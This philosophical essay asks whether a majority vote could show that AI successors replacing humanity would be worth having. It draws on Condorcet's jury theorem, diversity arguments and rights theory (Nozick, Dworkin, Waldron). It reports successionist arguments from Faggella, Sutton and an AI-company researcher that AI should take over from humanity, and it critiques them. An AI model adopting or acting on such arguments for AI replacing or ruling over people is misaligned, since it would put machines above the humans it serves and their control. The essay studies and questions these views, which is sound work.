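# Can a majority vote show whether AI successors would be worth having?

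## The question and the ideas it rests on

Successionism is the view that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for suitable AI to replace humanity. An AI successor is an AI system, or a population of them, that would replace humanity as the main holder of power or the main form of intelligent life. People might live on in comfort under machines that make every important decision, or they might die out; either would count as succession.

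Such a future would affect everybody, and the usual reason for giving everybody a say in it is fairness. Democratic theory offers another reason: under certain conditions, a large group voting on a question with a right answer is far more likely to find that answer than any one of its members. If those conditions held for AI successors, a majority vote would be evidence about whether such successors are worth having, and perhaps a reason to do as the majority says. It is much less clear whether the conditions do hold.

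### Who wants a successor

The phrase "worthy successor" comes from Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher. His podcast, The Trajectory, includes an interview series of that name about posthuman intelligences that "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". In September 2025 he organised an invitation-only symposium on the idea at the New York Academy of Sciences. Sigal Samuel, a journalist who attended, reported in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) that the audience included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that shape US government AI policy.

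At the symposium, Faggella argued, roughly, that perhaps nothing in the universe is rarer or more precious than consciousness, by which he means the ability to experience things and to matter morally. In his view, humanity carries it for now, as a torch carries a flame, but people should let AI take over because it might carry consciousness much further and might generate forms of bliss and moral value that people cannot imagine. His guests disagreed about how much of humanity should be part of that future. A biologist told Samuel that he hoped for a merger of humans with AI, which only a select group would make it through. A researcher from a major AI company thought it would be fine if no humans survived, because the machines had been trained on human writing and the human spirit would in some sense live on.

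Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and a founder of reinforcement learning (the training of machines by reward), reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. In *The future of AI*, the abstract of a talk, he writes that one may see AI as the "inevitable next big step" in how the universe develops, and that people should then embrace it. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he has also argued that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves, and that they might eventually assert their place as humanity's "successors". Much of the abstract's case rests on inevitability, which is not enough to support it, because something can be certain to happen and still be bad.

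Some critics reply that value is always value to someone, as Samuel puts it. The philosopher Émile Torres objects in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* (Truthdig, 2026) that the promised utopia leaves out humanity.

Successionists know they are a minority. One speaker at the symposium, the former congressman Brad Carson, said he wanted AI to remain a tool for human flourishing. Faggella told him he was in "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you". If that is right, a vote held today would go against succession, probably heavily. An argument from the reliability of majorities supports whatever verdict the majority gives, so opponents of succession could use it at least as readily as Faggella could.

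### Worth and permission

Successionism contains two claims, and people who argue about it often conflate them. The worth claim is that a world with AI successors in humanity's place would be valuable, or better than the available alternative. The permission claim is that it would be permissible to replace existing people with such successors, or to end human rule in their favour.

Suppose that a young family would get far more out of a large house than the widower who lives there alone. Even if he agrees, that doesn't give them the right to move in and put him out. Likewise, he has the right to leave the house to a nephew who will let it rot, but that right doesn't make this a good use of the house. Faggella's torch argument has the same gap between worth and permission. Every step before the last concerns worth, while the last, "so people should let it", concerns permission. The image of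 the torch doesn't connect the two, because a torch has no claim to go on burning.

The claim that AI successors would be worth having is also imprecise. If it means only that they would be valuable, a world of successors might meet that standard and still be much worse than a human civilisation that lasted another million years. If it means that they would be better than the alternative, its truth depends on what the alternative is. Successors might be worse than a long human future but easily better than a dead planet, so voters would need to know which comparison they were being asked to make.

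Advocates of a vote have not solved this. Steven Boykey Sidley, in Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires*, a column from February 2026, argues that democracies must put AI to the vote and then admits that he has "no idea what you would even ask on the ballot paper". At least three ballots are possible where succession is concerned:

- Would a world of such successors be better than one in which humans carry on? This asks for a judgment about worth.
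- Would it be permissible for them to take humanity's place? This asks for a judgment too, but about permission.
- Do you agree to let them take your place? This asks for consent. A voter can refuse it and still answer yes to the first question, as the widower can.

A "no" on the third ballot is not a mistake of any kind, and even many such votes are not evidence about the successors' worth. What a majority could show therefore depends first on which of these questions the voters thought they were answering.

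### Two defences of voting

Epistemic democracy defends democratic decisions on the ground that they tend to be correct by a standard independent of the vote. Fabienne Peter's *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism* takes its statement of the standard version from Christian List and Robert Goodin, who say that the aim of democracy is to "track the truth" and that democracy is preferable to other arrangements because, and insofar as, it does that. This defence therefore does not apply where majorities do not track the truth.

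The usual account of the position comes from the philosopher Joshua Cohen, in a 1986 passage that Schwartzberg (2015) quotes in *Epistemic Democracy and Its Challenges*. It has three parts. First, there is a standard of correct decisions that does not depend on current consensus or on the outcome of the vote. Second, a vote expresses a belief about what meets that standard, not just a preference. Third, people adjust their beliefs in light of what others believe, since those beliefs are evidence about the answer. A juror who votes "guilty" because she thinks the defendant did it is expressing such a belief, but if she votes that way because she wants to go home, her vote adds nothing to what we can learn from the count.

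The political theorist Hélène Landemore is among the best-known living defenders of the epistemic approach, which she traces to the Marquis de Condorcet's work of 1785. In *Majority Rule and the Wisdom of Crowds*, she argues that majority rule is valuable at least partly because it tends to produce smart decisions under the normal circumstances of politics. A vote on whether machines should succeed humanity would take place in quite different circumstances, and it is an open question how far the tendency would hold there.

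On the procedural view, a democratic decision is justified because the procedure treats people fairly, and it can stand even if it is wrong. When a village votes on which day to hold its market, there may be no right day, but the vote is still a decent way to settle the matter because it gives each villager an equal say. However, the fairness of a procedure is no reason to think its result is true, so anyone who cites a majority as grounds for believing the worth claim needs the epistemic defence or something like it.

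Under either defence, a vote can be treated as evidence about what to believe or as a binding decision about what to do. If nine in ten volcanologists expect an eruption, their agreement is an excellent reason to expect one, but it is not an evacuation order. After an election, the losing side accepts the winner's right to govern without concluding that its own votes were mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related distinction between the justification of democracy and its authority. A person may think that democracy is the best way to make decisions but deny that anyone has a duty to obey them.

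A vote can be evidence that a world of successors would be good, and it might oblige people to act as if that were so, but it cannot make such a world good. Permission is more complicated because consent changes what others may do. For example, a guest may enter once the host has said yes. A vote on permission might therefore be evidence of a moral fact that already held, or it might be an attempt to create one.

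### Who has asked for a public say

Calls for a public say over advanced AI mostly concern whether to build it, or how fast, and most of them seek the public's permission rather than its judgment. The best known is the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, organised by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute. It calls for a prohibition on AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks, to last until there is both "strong public buy-in" and a broad scientific consensus that developers will proceed safely and controllably. More than 50,000 people had signed it by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

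Under the Statement, scientists would judge whether superintelligence is safe, and the public would say whether it consents to it. The institute's director, Anthony Aguirre, also appeals to consent in its announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Chase Hardin, 2026), where he complains that no developer has been "asking humanity if this is OK". In a US poll that the institute released with the Statement, 64% held that superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable, so that majority also left the judgement about safety to scientists.

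Lazar and Pascal (2023), in *AGI and Democracy*, ask for a "democratic greenlight" before anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any cognitive task at least as well as the median human. They write that the future of AI, whatever it is, should be one "that we have consciously chosen together", and add that companies which accept "democratic inputs" still control the agenda. The journalist Garrison Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, makes the same complaint about Anthropic's chief executive. He argues that any legitimate process would start with whether to build AGI at all, and asks whether any public would choose to allow self-improving AI in a citizens' assembly or a "Brexit-scale referendum". Torres objects that companies have released AI without the public's "permission or consent", and expects that a vote would end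 the enterprise. All three arguments are procedural, in that they rest on the public's right to decide and don't require it to decide wisely.

Landemore's August 2026 essay, *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, comes closer to asking for judgment. It proposes a quick global consultation through the big AI platforms, then online deliberation among participants, then local and national citizens' assemblies that feed a global one. (A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, usually chosen by lot, who study an issue and deliberate before they report.) Part of her case is that people are owed a say, but she also cites a 2023 experiment in which Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project gathered principles from about 1,000 Americans and refined a model on them. They found its outputs less biased in some areas than those of the standard version. She concludes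 that public input "doesn't just confer legitimacy, it can make a model better". This epistemic claim has a result behind it, but researchers could measure the bias of the outputs afterwards, and nobody can check a verdict on successors that way before the succession happens.

A month later, in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, proposed a citizens' assembly, independent of companies and governments, on the speed of AI development. They argue, mainly on strategic grounds, that rival labs and states would each slow down if they trusted the others to do so, and that this trust requires verification and a witness all sides find credible.

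Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, argues that assemblies are very well suited to judging what a society values and how much risk it will accept, but badly suited to diagnosing a technical incident. Deciding whether AI successors would be worth having would require both value judgments and technical ones, because the answer depends on what matters and on what the successors would actually be like.

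Only one of these proposals concerns replacement itself, and it was a passing remark. In *AI*, a talk to safety researchers, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2024) mentioned people who think the planet would be better off with intelligent AI systems in place of human beings. "I disagree," he said, "we could take a vote on that." Russell may have meant that a vote would show those people to be wrong, or that it would show them to be outnumbered on a question the majority should decide.

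### The argument in five steps

Spelled out on the first reading, the thought behind such a vote would go like this:

1. There is a fact about whether a world with AI successors in humanity's place would be valuable, or better than the alternative on offer, and this fact does not depend on how anyone votes.
2. Voters are better than chance at judging it. Their competence, meaning the probability that a voter picks the correct one of two options, is above one half.
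3. They judge independently enough. One voter's being right or wrong carries little information about whether another is.
4. So a large majority is very probably right.
5. So people should follow its verdict.

Nobody appears to have published this argument about AI successors. It is a reconstruction from democratic theory, and it would be unfair to attribute it to Landemore, whose proposals concern what AI is for and how fast it should advance, or to Russell, who made only a passing remark. Its first three lines are close to the standard assumptions of epistemic democracy. The fourth comes from Condorcet's jury theorem, which relates the chance that the majority is correct to the number, competence and independence of the voters.

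The fifth line is less precise than the rest. "Follow" may mean "believe", which is a short step from the earlier lines, or it may mean "obey", which assumes that being right puts the majority in charge. Being a good judge does not obviously give anyone a right to command. The verdict is also about worth, so anyone who acts on it by replacing people is assuming the permission claim as well. Someone who thinks people have a right not to be replaced could accept the first four lines without accepting the fifth.

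## The case for trusting a large majority

Condorcet proved that the argument's fourth step, that a large majority is very probably right, follows from its second and third. An epistemic democrat who wanted people to trust a vote on AI successors would start with this proof, because it shows that a crowd can be very reliable even when its voters are barely competent. A newer and much more disputed defence relies on the variety of people in a crowd as well as their number.

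### Condorcet's theorem

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* entry describes a result about groups that choose by majority between two answers, one of them correct. The result assumes that every voter has the same competence, p (the probability of judging correctly), and that p is above one half. It also assumes that voters judge independently and vote for the answer they believe is correct. Under these assumptions, the probability of a correct majority rises with the size of the group (in odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches 1 as the group grows without limit.

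Even three voters with a competence of 0.6 each are more likely to be right by majority vote than any one of them is alone, although none has learned anything from the others. All three are right with probability 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 0.432, so the majority is right with probability 0.648.

Shteingart, Marom and colleagues (2020), in *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, give a short proof that larger groups are more likely to reach the right verdict, provided members vote independently and each has the same probability p, above one half, of being right. Suppose two people join a group with an odd number of members. They can change the verdict only if the group was split by a single vote and both of them vote against its majority. The group is more likely to have been right by one vote than wrong by one vote, by a factor of p/(1 − p), so the newcomers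 have more chances to do harm. But they are more likely to be both right than both wrong, by the square of that factor, so overall they are more likely to correct a wrong verdict than to overturn a right one.

As the number of voters grows, the majority becomes almost certain to be right because of the law of large numbers. A fair coin might land heads 60 times in 100 tosses, but 600 heads in 1,000 would be extremely unlikely, because chance deviations shrink as a proportion of the total even as they grow in absolute size. Independent voters with a competence of 0.51 are each right 51% of the time, like tosses of a slightly biased coin. Among a million of them, about 510,000 should be right, with a standard deviation of 500. The majority would be wrong only if the count fell 10,000 short of that, or twenty standard deviations.

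The theorem's standard figures are for smaller groups. *The metaethical dilemma of epistemic democracy* (Schamberger, 2021) takes them from Robert Goodin and Kai Spiekermann's *An Epistemic Theory of Democracy* (2018). If each voter has a 0.55 probability of being right, the majority in a group of 100 is right with a probability of about 0.85. In a group of 600, roughly the size of a large parliament, the probability is above 0.99.

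An electorate of billions would need far less competence. If four billion independent voters were each right 5,001 times in 10,000, the expected number of correct votes would be more than twelve standard deviations above half, so the majority would almost certainly be right. A defender of the vote therefore only has to claim that people's judgments lean very slightly towards the truth, not that the public understands machine consciousness. If those judgments lean slightly away from the truth, the same arithmetic makes the majority almost certainly wrong.

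### What a margin is worth

These figures apply before the votes are counted. After the count, people also know the margin and can work out how strongly it supports the winning answer.

Suppose that h people vote for answer A and k people for answer B, with h the larger number. If A is correct, then h voters were right and k were wrong, and the probability of exactly those votes is pʰ(1 − p)ᵏ. If B is correct, it is pᵏ(1 − p)ʰ. Dividing the first by the second shows how much better A explains the result. Most of the terms cancel, which leaves p/(1 − p) raised to the power h − k. By Bayes' rule, the odds on A after the vote are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. If the two answers were equally likely beforehand, and voters are as good at recognising A when it is correct as at recognising B when it is correct, then:

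odds that the majority is right = (p / (1 − p))ᵐ, where m is the margin in votes.

For p = 0.51, the fraction is about 1.04, so a margin of 10 votes gives odds of 1.5 to 1. A margin of 100 gives 55 to 1, and a margin of 1,000 gives about 2 × 10¹⁷ to 1.

The size of the electorate does not appear in the formula. In a vote of four billion people, a margin of 1,000 means 2,000,000,500 votes against 1,999,999,500. That looks like a tie, but the odds are still 2 × 10¹⁷ to 1. Someone who started with odds of a million to one against the winning answer would have to end with odds of about 200 billion to one in favour. The philosopher James Hawthorne, in *Voting in Search of the Public Good*, presents a result of this kind as a "Convincing Majorities Theorem" and argues that, where the conditions hold, the margin should persuade even members of the minority who started out sceptical.

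But believing those odds would be a mistake. If competence were 0.51, four billion independent votes should give the correct answer a lead of about 80 million, with a standard deviation of about 63,000. A lead of 1,000 is extremely improbable whichever answer is correct. Anyone who saw such a result should conclude that the voters' competence was below 0.51, or that their judgments were not independent, long before concluding that the winner was right.

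The Stanford Encyclopedia entry likewise calls the idea that huge groups are infallible untenable, and remarks that jury theorems which imply it "might be seen as arguments against their own premises". It defends the weaker claim that larger groups tend to be more reliable. A careful defender of a vote on successors would claim only this, and would treat a large majority as good evidence without putting a figure on its strength.

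### Unequal voters and longer ballots

The jury theorem's conclusion about very large groups doesn't require all voters to be equally good judges of whether machines should succeed humanity. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, note that a jury theorem still holds if the voters' average competence is above one half. If 55% of voters each had a 0.6 probability of being right and the rest had a 0.4 probability, the average would be 0.51, and the majority in a very large electorate would still almost certainly be right.

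However, adding people to a group isn't guaranteed to improve its judgment, because newcomers may be worse judges than the people already in it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out. A small panel of specialists could therefore outperform a larger, more mixed group. But a very large public can compensate for lower individual competence. Eleven independent specialists with a competence of 0.7 reach a correct majority with a probability of about 0.92. About 5,000 independent voters, the population of a small town, can match them with a competence of only 0.51.

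The margin formula can also be used to weigh the two groups' votes against each other. Each vote multiplies the odds that the voter's answer is right by p/(1 − p), so one specialist at 0.7 counts for about as much as 21 members of the public at 0.51. If all eleven specialists voted one way, a public margin of 233 the other way would cancel them out. The defender can therefore admit that philosophers are much better judges than the average voter and still side with the public. This calculation assumes that there are few specialists. A majority of ten thousand specialists would also be almost certain to be right, and if the public majority disagreed with it, at least one of the theorem's assumptions would have to be false.

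A ballot on the future of humanity might also need more than two options, such as a permanent ban on AI successors, a merger of humans and machines, or a world in which machines rule and people live on in comfort. List and Goodin prove that Condorcet's result extends to plurality voting, in which the option with the most votes wins. Each voter only has to be more likely to choose the correct option than any particular wrong one, so her chance of choosing correctly can be well below one half.

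Some of the probabilities that List and Goodin calculate for a correct outright winner are:

| Chance of voting for each option (correct one first) | 11 voters | 101 voters | 301 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51, 0.49 | 0.527 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
| 0.60, 0.40 | 0.753 | 0.979 | nearly 1 |
| 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 0.410 | 0.692 | 0.834 |
| 0.30, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.360 | 0.812 | 0.980 |

In the last row, each voter is wrong 70% of the time, but the errors are spread over four wrong answers, so with 301 voters the correct answer is almost certain to win. Its lead over the most popular wrong answer matters more than how often each voter is right.

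The best option may not be on the ballot, since there are many more bad policies than good ones. Goodin and Spiekermann reply, in a passage Schamberger quotes, that voters only have to pick the best of the alternatives in front of them. They also think the competence condition is easy to meet, because someone with no information would vote at random, and most people have picked up at least a little, whether out of interest or by accident. Schamberger doubts that this works for moral questions.

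The reply fits the claim that successors would be worth having compared with some alternative. But it gives a lot of power to whoever writes the ballot, because they choose the alternative. A large majority for successors over a dead planet would not be evidence that they are better than a long human future.

Some jury theorems also involve an easier question than how valuable a whole world would be. In one family that the Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes, each voter judges only what would be best for herself, and under assumptions like Condorcet's the majority tends to find what is best for most voters. This doesn't help much with successors, however, because most of the beings in the world being judged, including the AI systems and any people born later, would have no vote. At best, the majority would find out what was good for most of the humans alive at the time of the vote.

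### Galton's ox

The best-known evidence for the wisdom of crowds comes from a cattle fair that the statistician Francis Galton visited in 1906. Visitors competed to guess the slaughtered weight of an ox, and Galton analysed their guesses. The middle guess, or median, was within 0.8% of the true weight.

The mathematics resembles Condorcet's. If people's estimates are independent, come from the same distribution and are correct on average, then by the law of large numbers their mean approaches the truth as the number of estimates grows. The third condition matters most. If everybody had guessed too high because the ox had an unusually thick coat, another thousand guesses would only have brought the mean closer to a weight that was too high.

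An exact identity, which the economist Scott Page calls the Diversity Prediction Theorem, shows how the errors cancel. The squared error of the crowd's mean guess equals the average squared error of the individual guesses minus their variance. If an ox weighs 1,200 pounds and two people guess 1,100 and 1,360, their mean guess is 1,230, and its squared error is 900. The individual squared errors average 17,800 and the variance is 16,900, a difference of 900.

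Landemore takes the identity to show that differences among voters matter as much as their ability. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, rightly objects that nobody can simply raise one term while the other stays fixed. If the second person had guessed 1,500, the guesses would have varied more, but the mean would have missed by 100 pounds instead of 30.

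The ox story is evidence because the ox was weighed. Galton could compare the crowd's estimate with the true weight, and he could have gone back the next year to see whether the crowd would succeed again. Checks like this also show where the method fails. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* describes experiments in which Krause and colleagues compared diverse groups with able ones. Diverse groups could outperform able ones at estimating the number of marbles in a jar, but not when the same people tackled an abstract statistical problem.

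We have no way to measure the worth of AI successors, and there are no earlier successions on which the public has built up a record. Even after a succession, it would be hard to find a neutral judge. The successors might report that their world was wonderful, but they would have a stake in the answer, and the people who had voted might not be around to disagree. So nobody can tell whether the question is more like the marbles or more like the statistical problem. Galton's result shows that crowds can be very accurate, but a defender who extends it to successors has to argue that the conditions hold, because she can't point to a record of success.

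### Many kinds of mind

Condorcet's voters don't need to speak to each other. The other main argument for large groups, from Hong and Page's *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), is about people who work on a problem together. Hong and Page imagine an organisation that has tested 1,000 applicants for a job that involves a hard problem. It can hire either the 20 applicants who scored highest after the top scorer or 20 chosen at random. They find that the random group can do better.

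Their main evidence is a simulation in which they placed 2,000 possible solutions around a circle and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. Each problem solver was a simple program with three step lengths, such as 1, 4 and 11. From any starting point, it checked the solutions that many places ahead, moved whenever it found a better one, and stopped when none of its steps led to an improvement. In a group, each program took over where the previous one had stopped, and the search ended when none of them could find a better solution.

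In a typical run, the ten best programs averaged 87.1 when they worked alone, against 85.6 for ten random ones. But working as a group, the ten best scored 93.2 and the ten random ones 94.7. The best programs tended to have similar step lengths, so they got stuck in the same places. A random group was more likely to include a program that could continue when the others got stuck. In *Making the Difference*, Page uses the same idea to make a business case for diversity, arguing that people with different tools can do more together than their separate abilities would suggest.

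Landemore uses this result to argue for democracy. She argues that because nobody knows in advance which problems a society will face, nobody knows whose way of thinking it will need, and the easiest way to get enough variety is to include everyone. She calls this "Numbers Trump Ability". In her model, people deliberate to filter out bad ideas, then decide by majority vote. Her reasoning seems well suited to the question of AI successors, since few problems are less familiar.

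Hong and Page also offered a theorem to explain the simulation, and it has attracted fierce criticism. In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson showed that the theorem is false as stated, because problem solvers can switch back and forth forever between two equally good solutions and never reach the best one. She added that the theorem is trivial once this is fixed. It assumes that the full range of problem solvers will always find the best solution, that the best individual sometimes won't, and that any number of copies of that individual do no better than one. The theorem's "best" group consists entirely of such copies, so the assumptions already guarantee that everybody together will outperform it.

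Hong and Page had said in the original paper that the identical copies were an artefact of a simplified version, and that in the general version the best problem solvers are merely similar. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, report further replies that the problem with ties is easy to work around and that Thompson's other objections do little to weaken political theorists' use of the result. Thompson had also argued that the simulation showed the benefits of randomness, not diversity, because the most diverse groups she could construct did worse than typical random ones. According to Grim and colleagues, later work found diverse groups that regularly beat random ones. When they repeated the simulation on 1,000 random problems, the random group beat the group of best individual problem solvers 97.6% of the time, though by only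 about 2%.

They then showed that the result depends heavily on the kind of problem. In the original simulation, neighbouring solutions have unrelated values, and a program that does well on one problem has no advantage on the next. Grim and colleagues think its "best" performers were just the luckiest. When they made the problems smoother, so that neighbouring solutions had similar values, some programs did well on one problem after another, as real experts do. Groups of these experts typically beat the diverse groups. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, which reports another replication, is more sceptical. It concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models give no reliable evidence of when.

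This creates a dilemma for Landemore's argument from uncertainty. If judging AI successors is like questions people have faced before, about animal minds or the rise and fall of civilisations, then specialists' expertise should carry over and give them an advantage. If it is unlike anything before, a variety of perspectives may well help, but then we can't use the public's past successes to predict how well it will do.

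Romaniega attacks the political argument more directly. He lists the assumptions behind the theorem, including several that Landemore and Page leave out when they describe it informally. One is that no problem solver ever makes a solution worse. He proves that if this assumption is relaxed very slightly, a more able but less diverse group can outperform one that is as diverse as possible. His point is that the winner depends on which assumptions one picks, and he doesn't think either theorem shows anything about society. He also argues that Landemore's uncertainty about who will turn out to be helpful counts against her, because it means we can't tell who will lead the group astray. Landemore says that her argument can serve as a benchmark for designing institutions even if it doesn't describe the ones we have. That is a fair use of an idealised model only if the idealisation is of the right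 kind.

Romaniega also lists the assumption that all the problem solvers share one measure of value, so that whenever someone finds a better solution, the others recognise it as better. This is roughly true of engineers who want a more efficient engine. It isn't true of a vote on successors, which is supposed to settle what counts as better. Dan Faggella and Émile Torres could look at exactly the same world of flourishing machines, and Faggella would see a worthy successor to humanity while Torres would see a catastrophe.

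The theorem also can't apply to a choice between two options, a limit that *Cognitive Diversity, Binary Decisions, and Epistemic Democracy* (2015) highlights. Suppose the only answers are a better one and a worse one. The theorem requires somebody who can get from the worse to the better. Since nobody in the model ever moves to a worse answer, that person always ends up with the better one. But the theorem also requires that nobody always finds the best answer, so no group can meet both conditions.

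A more modest point still holds for the stage before the vote. Varied groups explore more possibilities and are less likely to get stuck in the same place, at least when a problem is rugged and can be approached in many ways. A worldwide consultation might suggest kinds of successors, or ways for humans and machines to share the world, that no laboratory had considered. This would help with the weakness in Goodin and Spiekermann's reply, because a majority can only choose the best option on the ballot, and a wider search could put better options there.

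### What billions of people would know

Suppose a global consultation has settled the options, and four billion people vote on whether a world of AI successors would be better than a specified human future. A defender of the result has to explain what the voters know that a laboratory's researchers or a few philosophers do not.

Her best answer begins with the point that judging whether successors would be better than humanity requires knowing what human life is worth, and nobody learns all of that from one kind of life. A hospice nurse in Manila has seen what people value when they have a week left to live. A farmer in Ethiopia may know what it means to work land that his great-grandchildren will work, and a former prisoner may know how much of a good life is possible with almost no freedom. The staff of a leading AI company are mostly well educated and well paid, and they chose careers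 in building AI. However clever they are, they are likely to miss some of what would be lost, and many will share the same gaps.

Some of what the public knows is also relevant to life under AI successors, if people survive. Hundreds of millions of people have lived under rulers, some of them well-meaning, who made decisions for them, and others have grown old in institutions where the food was good but nobody asked what they wanted. They have some idea of what such an arrangement does to a person over the years, which a philosopher who has only imagined it may well get wrong.

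The defender can also appeal to the variety of moral traditions. A small circle of philosophers may agree that conscious experience matters most, and if they are wrong, they all make the same mistake. People elsewhere give more weight to ancestors, God or duties towards a particular place. These views can't all be right, but a mistake that is common in one tradition may be rare in another, and in a large enough vote such mistakes could partly offset each other. Here the argument from diversity comes closest to Condorcet's, because differences in how people think help keep their errors independent.

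These arguments are more convincing about humanity than about the machines. The worth of a world of successors depends heavily on whether they would have experiences and what those would be like, and life as a nurse or a farmer teaches people little about either. A defender can reply that the specialists are largely guessing too, so the public loses little by ignoring them. Knowing how a system works is also different from knowing whether it would be good for it to exist. But most voters would probably get their facts about the systems from the companies that built them. If four billion people believed that the successors would be happy because the same few companies had told them so, their votes would add almost no evidence that it was true.

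## The reply that replacement is a question of rights

A rights theorist can agree with a large majority that a world of AI successors would be better, and still reject any plan to replace people. She would reply that people have a right not to be displaced, even by something better.

Suppose that Ruth owns a fine cello and plays it badly, while a girl on her street plays wonderfully on a cheap one. All forty members of the local orchestra vote that there would be better music if the girl had Ruth's cello. They are right, and Ruth agrees with them. If they then take the cello without her permission, they have still stolen it.

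Another four thousand votes would have made them surer about the music, which nobody disputed, but would have given them no more right to the cello. If Ruth gives the cello to the girl next week, the girl may keep it, even though nobody has learned anything new about the benefits. Similarly, a majority can be right about the worth claim without settling the permission claim.

### Why a better replacement is not enough

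The best-known modern version of this view comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (Nozick, 1974), he describes two ways for a moral theory to take rights seriously. It can make respect for rights a goal, so that people should act to keep the total number of violations as low as possible. Or it can treat rights as "side constraints", which limit what anyone may do in pursuit of any goal, even the goal of reducing violations. He imagines a mob that will kill and burn its way through part of a town unless someone punishes a man for the crime that enraged it. An official who knows that the man is innocent could reduce the number of violations by punishing him. The official should do so if respect for rights is a goal, but may not if rights are side constraints.

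Nozick prefers constraints because people are separate from one another. Someone who goes to the dentist accepts pain now to avoid worse pain later, and the person who suffers is the person who benefits. Nozick says that sacrificing some members of a society for others is different, because there is no "social entity" that makes the sacrifice for its own good. There are only individuals, and the one who is sacrificed gets nothing in return, although "his is the only life he has". This is especially clear with succession, because humans would make the sacrifice and machines that do not yet exist would benefit. Faggella's torch metaphor obscures this, since a flame that passes from one torch to another is supposed to be the same flame.

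Nozick also asks whether it would be all right to kill someone if you immediately created another person who would be just as happy, so that total happiness didn't fall. A utilitarian, who judges acts by the total happiness they produce, could object that the practice would frighten other potential victims, but would then have to explain what those people had reason to fear. Most people think the killing would be wrong anyway. If they are right, the wrong doesn't depend on how good the replacement is, so a better replacement wouldn't make the killing acceptable.

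Another of his examples is the "utility monster", a being that gains far more from every sacrifice than its victims lose. Utilitarianism seems to require sacrificing everyone to it. Successors with the unimaginable bliss that Faggella hopes for would nearly be utility monsters.

A constraint against killing people to make room for better beings doesn't depend on Nozick's political conclusions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, he held that the only legitimate state is a minimal one, restricted to protecting life, liberty, property and contract.

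The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who was no libertarian, compared rights to trumps in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). Just as a low trump beats a high card of another suit, a right defeats an appeal to the general welfare that would otherwise have been reason enough to act. Dworkin also worried about "external preferences", meaning preferences about what other people should have or how they should live. If a government counts these, some people will lose out because others despise them. An epistemic democrat can reply that this worry doesn't apply to her, because her voters express judgments, not preferences. But the comparison with trumps still applies, because a right defeats an appeal to the general welfare even when the judgment behind that appeal is perfectly accurate.

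Christine Korsgaard (1993) objects even to talk of side constraints, because it still presupposes that the business of morality is to bring something about, and only adds restrictions on how to do it. A rights theorist who agreed with her could say that the successionists' first mistake is to ask which world people should produce.

### Beings above us

Nozick's book also poses a problem for anyone who uses it to argue against AI successors. Most people think that animals may sometimes be made to suffer for the sake of humans, but that humans may not be made to suffer for one another. An absolute constraint that protects humans would explain this, and so would a hierarchy in which beings may be sacrificed for those above them but not for their equals. The two theories agree about every case that people have actually faced, because nobody has met a being above us. Nozick raises the possibility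 that humans hold the middle rank in such a hierarchy ("Perhaps we occupy status 2!"), in which case we could be sacrificed for the beings above us.

He imagines visitors from another planet who pass through all our stages of moral development in childhood and then through fourteen more. They can't explain the later stages to us, but they report that, as morally mature beings, they can see that humans may be sacrificed for their sake. He also asks whether one human might sacrifice another for the benefit of such beings, which is close to what some successionists propose. He doesn't settle the matter.

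Past cases can't decide between the two theories, but we can ask what about people gives them protection. Nozick himself suggests that it has to do with their ability to shape their lives according to some overall plan. People wouldn't lose this ability if a cleverer being arrived. Defenders of the hierarchy would have to explain why a being with more of this ability may kill beings that have plenty of it. The visitors' word isn't a good enough reason, since they stand to gain.

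### Taking the question off the ballot

In *Rights and Majorities* (Waldron, 1990), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron notes that philosophers usually contrast rights with utility, while political theorists contrast them with majority rule. Philosophers are asking whether a decision is right on its merits, and political theorists whether it was made in the proper way. Waldron might vote for a lower speed limit in California because he thinks lives matter more than fast cars, and still believe that the limit should stay as it is if most voters disagree. Ruth has so far objected that better music is not a good enough reason to take her cello, but she could also object that the orchestra had no right to decide the matter by vote.

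The most famous legal statement of this second complaint is the U.S. Supreme Court's *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943). West Virginia's education board had ordered schoolchildren to salute the flag. Jehovah's Witnesses refused because they regarded the flag as a graven image. Schools expelled their children, and the parents faced fines and jail. Three years earlier, the Court had upheld a similar rule, partly because it thought people should fight such matters out "in the forum of public opinion". Justice Robert Jackson replied that the purpose of a Bill of Rights was to place certain subjects beyond the reach of majorities. He wrote that the rights to life, liberty, property, free speech and worship, along with other fundamental rights, "may not be submitted to vote".

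The earlier decision had also pointed out that judges have no special competence in education. Jackson largely agreed but thought it didn't matter, because judges act "not by authority of our competence but by force of our commissions". A rights theorist can similarly argue that however good voters are at judging possible worlds, nobody has given them the authority to decide what happens to other people's lives.

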